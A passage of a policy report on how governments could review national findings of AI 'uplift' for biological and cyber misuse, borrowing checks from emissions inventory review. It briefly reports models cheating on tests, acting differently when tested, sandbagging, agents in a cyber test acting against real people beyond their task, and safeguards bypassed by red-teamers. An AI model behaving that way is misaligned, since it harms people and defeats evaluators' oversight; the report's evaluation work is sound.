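| Incident data | Misuse that someone has detected in the real world | Undetected misuse, and what the attackers would have achieved without AI |

Only the trial measures uplift directly, because it alone includes people working without AI. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what any safety evaluation measured and which claims that measurement supports. An automated test can support the claim that a model answers hard biology questions correctly, but not the claim that a beginner using the model would succeed in a laboratory.

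Automated tests are much cheaper than trials, and testers can repeat them for each new model. But NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of ten government institutes, warns that models may score well by exploiting loopholes, such as looking up answers online, and may behave differently when they detect a test. AISI reported in July 2026 that it found cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability.

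Red-teaming is better suited to measuring safeguards than uplift. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to get past the protections against biological misuse on one leading model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. AISI points out that getting a model to answer doesn't show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

Incident data may be most useful for estimating how much harm people cause without AI, which is the baseline for measuring uplift. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) builds its no-AI baseline from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review.

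### Three trials from 2025 and 2026

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied beginners working in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half of them could use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. For cybersecurity, AISI commissioned a trial from RAND, a US research institute. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) tested participants on three multi-stage practice challenges between September 2025 and January 2026.

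| Trial | Participants | Comparison group | Main result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 biology novices | Internet with AI tools blocked | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI and 6.6% without, a ratio of 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 biology novices | Internet without AI | Answers 4.16 times as accurate with AI | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people, from novices to technical users | No AI | On the easiest challenge, 18 points more completions among novices and 5 among technical users | Not given in RAND's summary, which calls the estimates generally insignificant |

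The laboratory trial is less reassuring than its main result suggests. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four of the 77 with AI and five of the 76 without:

(4/77) / (5/76) = 0.79

One more success in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 0.99. The confidence interval runs from a three-quarters cut in the success rate with AI to a rate more than two and a half times as high. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

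Other results from the same trial look more favourable to AI. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks put the uplift at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, but the researchers added this analysis because so few people had finished. A government could truthfully summarise the trial as "no significant uplift" or as "AI users got further at almost every step". Hong and colleagues had registered their main outcome in advance, so readers can tell which result the researchers originally meant to rely on.

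The much higher figure from Zhang and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because they measured answers rather than laboratory work. AISI also found a large effect on written work. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure compared with a group using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The ratio of success rates is smaller. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, their odds would have been 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The AI group's odds would then have been 4.7 times that, or 1.175, which is a success rate of 54 per cent, 2.7 times as high.

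One explanation for the gap between written and laboratory results is that beginners lack hands-on skill that a chatbot can't teach. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found in the participants' conversations that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so repeating the trial with them might well show more uplift.

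### A result that went out of date in a month

In the cybersecurity trial that RAND published on 28 May 2026, participants had eight hours, and almost none completed the harder challenges, with or without AI. Four weeks after publication, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs and carry out long tasks by itself. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple instructions that required no real knowledge of cybersecurity.

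This second study had no control group, so it is not strictly an uplift trial. But if beginners almost never complete a challenge alone and an agent completes it for them, the uplift on that challenge must be close to 100 percentage points for anyone who can install the agent. A government that had based a finding on the May results would have reported little uplift when a widely available product already provided a lot of it.

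Nobody defended the practice systems, so the figure would probably be lower against a well-run company. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders to future tests, although this would make the tests more expensive and the results would depend on the defenders' skill.

### Choices that change the result

Measured uplift depends on who takes part, because beginners usually have more to gain. In the RAND trial, AI helped novices more than technical users on the easiest challenge, though the evidence for the difference is weak. A smaller gain could still be more dangerous, since an extra 5 points for people who are already close to succeeding could matter more than an extra 18 for people who would get stuck at the next stage.

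What the control group can use matters just as much. Hong and colleagues blocked AI summaries in search engines and let the control group read online forums but not post questions. For one task, Zhang and colleagues gave all the novices a key research paper, which they think probably narrowed the gap between the groups. A control group with no AI is also becoming artificial, since ordinary search engines now include it. Testers could instead let the control group use last year's models, but each new model might then show only a small uplift over the previous one while total uplift kept growing. Emissions rules avoid a similar problem by measuring change against a fixed base year.

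Testers also have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's ability. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one model and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points without changing the model. People are often poor at elicitation. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat the novices using them, and 40 per cent of the AI group in the laboratory trial never uploaded a picture for the model to analyse. A government that wanted a low uplift figure could get one by giving participants little training.

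If testers tune their instructions until a model does well on particular questions, its score may overstate how well it would do on others. NAAIMES therefore recommends tuning on one set of questions and reporting results from another that the testers have not looked at.

Uplift can be tested with a model's safeguards on or off. The laboratory trial used models without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40 per cent of those had to try at least three more times. By contrast, 89.6 per cent of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Testing with safeguards on shows what an ordinary user can get today, while testing with them off is closer to what a determined attacker could get, since AISI has found a way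 past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

Finally, results differ between models of the same generation. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human studies from 2023 to 2026 and lists one that found an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. The models tested can also change during a trial. When two new models came out during the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues gave them to the participants.

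### What governments publish now

AISI's odds ratio of 4.7 is probably the closest result to a national AI uplift finding so far. It has a comparison group and a confidence interval, but AISI attributes it to "frontier models" without naming them. The Trends Report combines results to show how AI is developing and is not meant to compare particular models. It also withholds the details of high-risk tasks and says that AISI may generally underestimate what models can do.

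AISI is more open about cybersecurity, where it has published separate assessments of models such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) reports that AISI shares chemistry and biology findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments. Allied governments may therefore know much more about British findings than the public does.

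An incident can also interrupt testing. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes AI agents in a cyber test acting against real people outside the limits of their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its work around the start of October 2026, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified settings. CAISI can therefore probably test closer to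 the worst case than most outside researchers, but can publish less of what it finds.

The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has since become less open. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had recently begun giving informal reports to a White House office. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell what standard American testers are applying.

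In the EU, the companies that make the most capable models must test them, under the supervision of the European Commission's AI Office. NAAIMES notes that an appendix to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show both internal and external validity, meaning that the test was sound and that its results apply outside the test. These requirements apply to evidence from companies, but they would also be sensible for a government's uplift finding.

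### Joint tests and the beginnings of a common method

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models together. Later that year they jointly examined an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. In 2025 a wider group of countries ran an exercise on AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

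AISI describes these as tests of models, not trials with people. Joint testing also differs from review because countries that run a test together share responsibility for the result, whereas a review team afterwards checks work that others did.

The joint tests have nevertheless helped to create a group of government specialists who could agree on methods. Their network, NAAIMES (the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science), includes Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the main points of agreement from the members' discussions, including a meeting in San Diego in 2025. Testers should:

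- state the purpose of a test before they run it
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- report uncertainty
- explain how the results support any claim about the real world.

These principles resemble the transparency that inventory reviewers demand, but they don't specify which comparison group to use or how many participants to recruit. Members also left open how flexible report templates should be and how much information testers should share. The Canadian institute has since argued for sharing as much as possible while withholding sensitive details, such as test questions about chemical or biological weapons, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

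The network completed its first detailed guidance in July 2026, drawing heavily on draft guidance from CAISI. It explains how to choose an existing automated test, set up the model, keep records and check for cheating. It doesn't cover red-teaming, how to interpret results, or most of the extra problems of testing agents. It also leaves out human uplift studies, for which it refers readers to suggestions from RAND.

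There is therefore a common method for one part of an uplift finding, but researchers have not supplied one for the whole finding, and neither has the network. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much novice uplift is meaningful, and Aguirre and colleagues call for standard benchmarks for uplift in cyber operations. The network says it may cover uplift studies in future, but its next priority is agents.

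### An uplift finding beside an emissions estimate

| | Emissions estimate | Uplift finding |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Tonnes of CO2 equivalent | Percentage points, ratios, odds or time saved, on tasks that the testers choose |
| Adding up | Sources add up to a national total | Neither tasks nor AI systems add up |
| Stability | A past year's emissions stay the same, though estimates of them may improve | A new model or better tools can change the answer within months |
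| Default values | The IPCC prints them for most sources | None agreed |
| Uncertainty | Usually 3 to 8 per cent for a national total | In the laboratory trial, anything from a quarter to 2.6 times the success rate without AI |

Uplift doesn't add up because people usually have to complete several steps to succeed. Suppose a bicycle repair has three steps, and that beginners have a 50 per cent chance of managing each of the first two and a 10 per cent chance of managing the last. If the chances are independent, their overall success rate is:

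0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.5 per cent

An AI system raises the first two chances to 90 per cent but doesn't help with the last step:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1 per cent

The gains on the separate steps add up to 80 percentage points, but the uplift on the whole repair is only 5.6. If beginners could never manage the last step, the uplift on the whole repair would be zero. In the laboratory trial, the AI group was similarly ahead at nearly every step but did not complete the core tasks more often. A government that tested only the early steps could greatly overstate the uplift. If it tested only the complete task, it could miss progress that will matter once a later model helps with the difficult step.

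The uplift from different AI systems can't simply be added together. If two chatbots each give an uplift of 15 points, a person who uses both will probably gain far less than 30, because the chatbots help with much the same things. Reviewers therefore have no national total to check, and there is no obvious equivalent of a key category.

Like an emissions estimate for 1990, an uplift finding can remain correct about what was measured, in this case one model in one test, but policymakers need to know what people can do now. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the faster rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year. Task length is not a measure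 of uplift, but the RAND challenges show how quickly it can affect uplift. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that conclusions about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that each one state the conditions under which it remains valid.

Default values would let a country without its own testers produce a rough estimate of uplift, as the IPCC's tier 1 factors do for emissions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* is a step toward such values. Its method starts with a model's scores on two cyber benchmarks. For one type of attack, experts then estimate a range for how much a model with those scores would change each part of the risk. The method also uses LLMs as estimators to cover more cases.

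The conversion from scores to uplift is the weak point. An IPCC default for coal is based on measurements of coal's carbon content, whereas these values are based on expert judgement about what people could do with a model. Such judgements have been wrong before. In the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the share that did.

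## Applying the inventory checks to a national AI uplift finding

Most of the checks that reviewers apply to an emissions inventory would also work on an AI uplift finding if governments first agreed on how to test uplift. The checks would catch mistakes in how a state ran its trial and in what it concluded from the results, but they could not establish how dangerous an AI system is.

### An invented finding

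The state, the trial and the limit in this example are invented. The state wants to know whether an AI system helps beginners carry out a practice cyberattack. It recruits 120 beginners and randomly assigns 60 to work with the system and 60 to work without it. Nine succeed without AI (15 per cent) and 15 with it (25 per cent). The state reports "no significant uplift". Governments have agreed that a system needs extra safeguards unless its uplift is below 20 percentage points.

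The measured uplift is 10 points, but another 120 people would have produced a somewhat different number. A 95 per cent confidence interval shows how different it might plausibly be:

standard error = √(0.15 × 0.85/60 + 0.25 × 0.75/60) = 0.0725, or 7.25 points

interval = 10 ± 1.96 × 7.25 = about −4 to +24 points

The interval includes zero, so the trial does not prove that the AI system helped anyone, and the government's statement is statistically correct. But the interval also includes 20, so the trial doesn't show that uplift is below the limit. A minister who reads "no significant uplift" will probably think that it does.

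### An agreed method

Reviewers can't check whether a state followed a standard method until one exists. The most complete candidate for a standard on trials is *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines drawn from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. It includes a standard form for stating a result, which gives the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the estimated change and its interval, the comparison group and the period. The invented state would have to replace its misleading phrase with a statement that access to the system raised beginners' success on this exercise by an estimated 10 points, with an interval of −4 to +24.

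These guidelines are a proposed starting point for a standard, and nobody has piloted them yet. According to the same paper, organisations also disagree about what "uplift" means. RAND used it for any gain in human performance from AI, Britain's AI Security Institute for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI for changes between versions of a model. Two governments exchanging uplift findings could therefore be reporting different things.

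Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who run such trials. The interviewees proposed shared libraries of tasks, standard comparison groups for common settings and AI model versions that stay fixed throughout a study. The shared tasks and comparison groups would provide much of the standardisation that the IPCC's manual provides for emissions. UNFCCC rules also let developed countries use their own methods if these are compatible with the manual, well documented and scientifically based. Uplift testers would need the same freedom to keep up with new kinds of AI system.

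An agreed list of tasks has two drawbacks. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route to a harmful goal doesn't rule out uplift on routes nobody studied. A state that had completed the whole list might forget this. Developers could also train their systems to do badly on tasks they knew about. Governments could reduce this risk by publishing the design of the trial and keeping the tasks secret. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, includes secret test content among its best practices for checking AI agreements.

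Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI companies to be free to choose their own measures of safety, rather than only confirm the ones a company selected. Inventory reviewers do not have that freedom. While the science of AI uplift is still new, reviewers who could question the choice of test would probably find more problems. But two teams could then judge the same trial differently, and Greece complained about this kind of inconsistency in 2008.

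### Tables with codes for what nobody tested

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) already provides a 28-item checklist for developers' reports on automated chemical and biological tests. A report should state the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, how testers drew out its ability, and which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out. Each item earns a full point, half a point or nothing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the checklist to three developers' reports from spring 2025, so outsiders can use it without special access.

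Most of these items would fit a trial with people, although the checklist was not designed for one. It would need extra rows for how the testers recruited participants, how much training participants received and what the comparison group could use. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the checklist measures the quality of the reporting, so a bad test can get full marks if the report describes it fully.

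The inventory's codes for empty cells could carry over with small changes, plus two additions:

| Code for uplift | Meaning | Nearest inventory code |
|---|---|---|
| Not tested | The system might help with this task, but nobody has checked | NE (not estimated) |
| Not applicable | The system lacks a function that the task requires, such as reading images | NA (not applicable) |
| Included elsewhere | The result is part of a test of a longer task | IE (included elsewhere) |
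| Withheld | The state has a result but considers it too dangerous to publish | C (confidential) |
| Automated only | The state has tested the model, but not people using it | None |
| Lapsed | The result is for an earlier version of the system | None |

The invented state tested only one cyber exercise. A standard table would also include a column of cells marked "not tested", which would help keep readers from mistaking missing tests for good news. The "lapsed" code follows a proposal by Brundage and colleagues that audit findings should expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

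Choosing the rows of the table is harder than choosing the codes. The IPCC can list nearly every source of greenhouse gas because the physical processes are known, but nobody can list every way to misuse an AI system. A state could therefore fill in every row of its table and still leave out an important one. States would also have no equivalent of the rule that lets them skip very small sources, because that rule compares each source with a national total, and AI uplift has no such total.

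### Recomputing the result

This check would carry over almost unchanged. Instead of a compiler's spreadsheets, reviewers would need one line of data per participant (group, result, attendance and model version), the program that analysed the data, and the testers' preregistered plan.

A reviewer with the counts of 9 and 15 successes could see within minutes that the interval runs up to 24 and that the summary doesn't mention this, which is the main fault in the invented finding. The reviewer would not need to know anything about the practice attack.

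A reviewer could also check whether the method specified in advance which participants to count. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, AI users did better at growing cells, one of the tasks, but the difference across all 153 participants was just short of significance (P = 0.059, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was significant, with success rates of 79.7 per cent with AI and 62.5 per cent without (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues published both results, but without a rule set in advance, a government could pick whichever it preferred.

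They also lowered the pass mark for another task to a fifth of its original level after the study ended. They did this before they knew which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour one group. A reviewer can confirm that order of events from dated records. The reviewer can also check the assignment to groups, because an independent statistician generated it from a public source of random numbers at times registered in advance.

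Recomputing has a limit, because competent analysts often get different numbers from the same data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a large study of the social and behavioural sciences in which 74 per cent of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original, but only 34 per cent closely matched its estimate. If a review team calculated an uplift of 13 points and the state had reported 10, the difference would not prove that the state had made an error. The agreed method would therefore have to specify the analysis as well as the trial.

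Repeating a trial with new people is a far bigger job. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

### Comparison across countries and years

The success rate of the group without AI is the closest equivalent to an implied emission factor. Suppose that beginners in five other countries complete the same exercise without AI about 30 per cent of the time. The invented state's 15 per cent would then stand out, and reviewers could ask whether it had recruited weaker participants or given them less time. The success rate without AI also limits how much AI can raise it, so it is a sensible number to examine first.

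Current trials are too different for such comparisons, even when they use the same term, "novices", for their participants. Half of the novices in the laboratory trial came from biological fields. Zhang and colleagues tested ten novices from fields such as English and philosophy, who worked through many sets of questions over two months. They also tested 47 novices with a scientific background and programming experience, most of whom did a single task.

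Comparison over time is harder still. Emissions compilers can recalculate 1990 emissions with a better method, but testers can't retest the volunteers of 2025 as they were then. People also get better at using AI. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues worried about a "boiling frog" problem, in which the point of comparison keeps shifting and hides a large rise in what AI can do.

Testers could partly solve this by including an old model in every new trial. If its measured uplift rose from 10 to 15 points between two trials, the extra 5 points would have to come from the participants, the comparison group or chance, because the model was the same. Testers could then better judge how much of a new model's uplift came from the model itself. METR reports that adding another model is straightforward once a team has recruited its participants, although each model would still need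 enough people for a precise result.

Developers would have to keep old model versions available, and at present they often don't. One interviewee's team found that a model had started refusing requests it used to accept, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. An article in The Global Observatory similarly argues that if the yearly risk assessments from the UN's scientific panel on AI aren't comparable, nobody will be able to tell whether AI policy is working.

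### Choosing which risks to test first

Uplift findings have no national total from which to pick key categories, so governments would have to rank tasks by the harm they could lead to, a judgement as much political as technical. Governments could then require trials for the highest-ranked tasks and accept automated tests for the rest.

METR proposes that developers run automated tests on every new model and that researchers run trials about twice a year to check whether those tests are a good guide. A trial for each release is unrealistic, since four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial. METR accepts that the proposal works only where a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release. If anyone can download the model, a trial that finds a problem four months after release comes too late.

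Ranking by harm also prioritizes the tests that are hardest to run. METR's example is whether AI could help a team of experts design a new kind of weapon. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is difficult to define when nobody has done the task before. Inventories use the best methods for the most important sources, but there may be no workable method for the most important uplift questions.

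Small probabilities also make review harder. Suppose AI raised a skilled group's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. If the outcome were disastrous enough, this increase would matter more than a 10-percentage-point increase among beginners. A trial would need about 7,800 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the smaller increase. Reviewers should therefore expect findings on some of the worst risks to rely on expert judgement rather than trial data, which would leave them little to recompute.

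### Inspecting the testing institution

An inspection depends less on settling the science of uplift than the other checks do. A visiting team could ask to see the logs, and could ask who assigned the participants to groups, whether the graders knew which group each result came from, and which version of the model ran on which day.

Hong and colleagues offer an example of a good answer. Only two coordinators knew which group each participant was in. They collected the samples and mixed them together before anyone assessed them, and took no part in the marking. Four of the 76 people in the control group admitted using some AI despite the blocks, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested teaching the two groups at separate times, and offering an amnesty at the end so that people would admit to cheating.

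Greece failed on the question of whether its organisation could do the work again the next year, and that question also applies to uplift findings. METR found that the main obstacle to running more trials was a shortage of skilled people, especially for operations, rather than a shortage of money. A state whose only experienced team left after one trial could not update its finding.

Even after a visit, reviewers would have to take a good deal on trust. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, by how much the auditor must take on trust. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, a standard that emissions reviewers never reached either.

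Many states have no testing institution to inspect and would have to rely on another country's findings. Others may depend on the developer for access to the model. Reviewers should ask what the developer could veto, because even a well-run laboratory can't make up for a test the developer didn't let it run.

### The rule on unanswered questions

The UNFCCC rule that a country's failure to provide information counts against it would suit reviews of uplift findings well, because the state that runs the tests holds nearly all the evidence. If the invented state refused to release its counts, the review team would report that the state had not shown that its finding followed the agreed method.

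The team should not then conclude that uplift is above 20 points. The inventory rule concerns the quality of the report, not the emissions figure. Missing information about a trial may have many causes, including a poor archive, and is weak evidence of what the AI system can do.

The rule could also penalize a state that wants to answer but might be unable to because the developer kept the logs of what participants asked the system. Governments could avoid this by agreeing to publish a finding only after securing the right to show reviewers the records. Some refusals will have a real security reason, and the rule alone gives reviewers no way to tell these from excuses.

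### A conservative rule for uplift

An AI rule modelled on Kyoto's safety margins would use the top of the interval for estimated uplift whenever a state claimed that uplift was below the limit. The hypothetical state would therefore have a recorded uplift of 24 points and would need the extra safeguards.

Governments would have to decide how cautious to be, and in this case that choice would determine the result. The upper bound of a 95 per cent interval is much stricter than the 75th percentile that Kyoto's conservativeness factors used for emissions after the base year.

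| Figure entered | Calculation | Uplift | Below the limit of 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured difference | 25 − 15 | 10 points | Yes |
| 75th percentile, as under Kyoto | 10 + 0.67 × 7.25 | 15 points | Yes |
| Top of the 95% interval | 10 + 1.96 × 7.25 | 24 points | No |

The case for the stricter version is stronger for AI than it would have been for emissions. If reviewers let through an emissions figure that is slightly too low, a little more carbon dioxide enters the air, whereas an uplift figure that is too low could leave a dangerous system on sale without safeguards.

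A state that disliked the figure of 24 could run a larger trial. The table assumes that the success rates stay at 15 and 25 per cent. Its last column gives the approximate chance that a new trial would produce an interval entirely below 20 if true uplift is 10 points.

| People per group | 95% interval at the same success rates | Chance of showing uplift below 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | −4 to +24 | 3 in 10 |
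| 122 | 0 to just under 20 | 5 in 10 |
| 247 | +3 to +17 | 8 in 10 |

With about 122 people per group, the top of the interval would fall just below 20. But a state that planned a trial of that size would have only an even chance of passing, because luck could push the measured uplift above 10. To be reasonably safe, it would need four times as many people as it first recruited.

At 122 per group, the bottom of the interval would also rise just above zero, so the same trial that showed uplift to be under the limit would oblige the government to stop writing "no significant uplift". The present incentive is flawed because a government that wants a reassuring headline does best with a small trial, which rarely finds anything significant. Under the conservative rule, a small trial would count against that government.

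The rule would be hard on states with little money and on studies that need participants who are difficult to recruit. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers had a median of 110 participants, slightly fewer than the invented study. Most of them would give intervals too wide to pass unless the measured uplift was close to zero. A state could reasonably object that the rule punished it for testing, while a neighbour that had not tested had no figure to adjust. Reviewers would therefore have to treat "not tested" at least as severely as a wide interval.

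A state could also exploit the rule by choosing a task that is too hard. When almost nobody succeeds in either group, the interval in percentage points becomes narrow. The laboratory trial was too small to answer its main question, yet the top of its interval would be only about 7 points, well within a limit of 20. Expressed as a ratio, the same results allow for success rates up to 2.6 times as high with AI. Governments could prevent this by accepting only tasks that an agreed share of the comparison group can complete, or by setting limits on both the percentage-point difference and the ratio.

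Some researchers would object to the rule on principle. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies because regulators don't currently face a single yes-or-no decision, and recommends describing how AI changes what people do instead. Description is more useful for understanding a risk. But once governments attach safeguards to a limit, they face a yes-or-no decision, and without a rule they will base it on the summary.

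The 33 guidelines for AI trials, by contrast, recommend much stronger evidence than usual (p < 0.005) before anyone announces a new effect of AI, because early false alarms could set a bad precedent. By that standard, about 23 of the invented state's 60 AI users would have had to succeed, an uplift of 23 points. A system could therefore be over the limit before its uplift counted as established. Reviewers can still use both rules if they apply the strict threshold to claims that AI helps and the conservative rule to claims that a system is safe. They should report the 10 and the 24 side by side, since 10 remains the best single estimate.

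### When there is no default to substitute

The conservative rule takes the figure of 24 from the state's own data, so it needs no outside number as long as the trial itself was sound. This weakens the objection that AI has no counterpart to the IPCC's default factors, which Kyoto's reviewers could substitute for a country's own.

If the country ran no trial, or an unsound one, reviewers would have no usable national result to enter. They could borrow another country's finding for the same version of the same model. Borrowing suits AI better than emissions because a chatbot may be the same product in Athens and Ottawa, while lignite differs from one mine to the next. The trial participants would still differ, and they might have worked in a different language.

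A general default would be much weaker. The nearest candidate is Hong and colleagues' estimate that AI was unlikely to raise success on a typical task in their laboratory by more than a factor of 2.6. That estimate applies to models from mid-2025 and one kind of biology, so reviewers who used it for a cyberattack in late 2026 would be inventing a number. They should instead leave the cell marked "not tested" and apply the consequences of that entry.

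### What a finding could pass without showing

Suppose that the invented state repeated its trial with 250 people per group, published everything and passed every check, with an interval of +3 to +17 percentage points. Its participants might still have used the AI system badly. The interval accounts only for chance variation in who took part and how they performed on the day. If better training would have raised the success rate with AI from 25 to 45 per cent, reviewers could not tell this from the state's data.

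METR thinks this is a real possibility for trials in general, since participants may be slow to learn and outside developers can take months to build tools that make a model more useful. But in the laboratory trial, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped. Reviewers could check how many hours of training participants received and compare this with other countries, but they could not work out how well a skilled user would have done.

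The AI system itself might also perform below its real ability in a test, which is known as sandbagging. Harack and colleagues count this among the open problems in evaluating models. Greenhouse gas inventories have no counterpart to it, because the emissions from burning coal don't depend on whether an inspector is present.

The checks also could not show that the agreed exercise measures real danger. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and let them do the steps as separate tasks. Someone working alone would have to obtain the materials, set up the equipment and join the steps together, and AI might help with those parts more or less than with the ones tested. A researcher working on a cyber trial told Paskov and colleagues that if the tasks aren't realistic, "who cares about the uplift". An unrealistic task in the agreed method, like a wrong IPCC factor,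 would produce the same error in every country, so comparing countries would not expose it.

### A substitute for the atmosphere

A second trial, run by another country on the same frozen model with new participants, is the most obvious counterpart to checking an inventory against atmospheric measurements. It would independently test the first state's staff and recruitment but not the agreed tasks, which both trials would share, so it resembles a second inventory more than an atmospheric measurement.

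Reviewers could also check an institution's methods with a harmless exercise, such as the bicycle repair, for which several other teams had already found that a particular AI system gave about 15 points of uplift. If the institution found only 2 points for the same system, reviewers would have reason to doubt how it trained its participants and whether its low figures for weapons were right.

Records of real attacks are a closer equivalent to atmospheric measurements, because they don't depend on a test protocol. Cyberattacks are common enough that a sharp rise in successful attacks by unskilled people might show up in these records, which would cast doubt on a government's report of little uplift. But the records miss undetected attacks, and a rise could have other causes, such as a newly discovered flaw in common software.

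Staggered product launches offer another kind of outside evidence. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that companies often release products in phases, which lets researchers compare people who have a new system with similar people still waiting for it. Nobody would study weapons this way, but researchers could measure how much faster beginners learn ordinary laboratory techniques or find faults in their own software. If AI helped these beginners greatly at work but hardly at all in the government's trial of similar skills, reviewers could start by asking about that difference. The comparison is possible only until everyone has the system, and it requires the company's cooperation.

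None of this checks a finding on biological weapons uplift nearly as well as atmospheric measurements check reported methane emissions. Attacks are so rare that a year without one is no evidence of low uplift, and a government can't wait for an attack before checking its figures.

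## Confidentiality, timing and consequences in a review of AI findings

Before reviewers could check a national AI uplift finding, governments would have to settle who may see the evidence, how often reviews take place and what happens after an unfavourable one. Inventory review has rules on all three, but these rules suit AI less well than inventory review's technical checks do.

### How inventory reviewers handle secrets

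Under UNFCCC decision 13/CP.20, a country can declare data confidential but must still show the data to reviewers. The country explains its grounds, including any domestic law. Once the review team has promised to protect the data, the country submits enough for the team to judge whether it followed the agreed method. Reviewers must keep the data confidential even after they leave the team.

Under UNFCCC's *Code of practice for the treatment of confidential information* (2003), reviewers sign an agreement, are told that they are personally liable for leaks, and may not put confidential data in their report. During a visit, the country can let the team read the data under its supervision.

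UNFCCC's *Treatment of confidential data in the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories* (2003) reports that only 13 countries made confidentiality claims from 2000 to 2002, mainly about industrial processes. If a country has only one ammonia plant, for example, its ammonia figures could reveal the plant's output to competitors. The country can instead publish a combined figure for several industries and show reviewers the breakdown.

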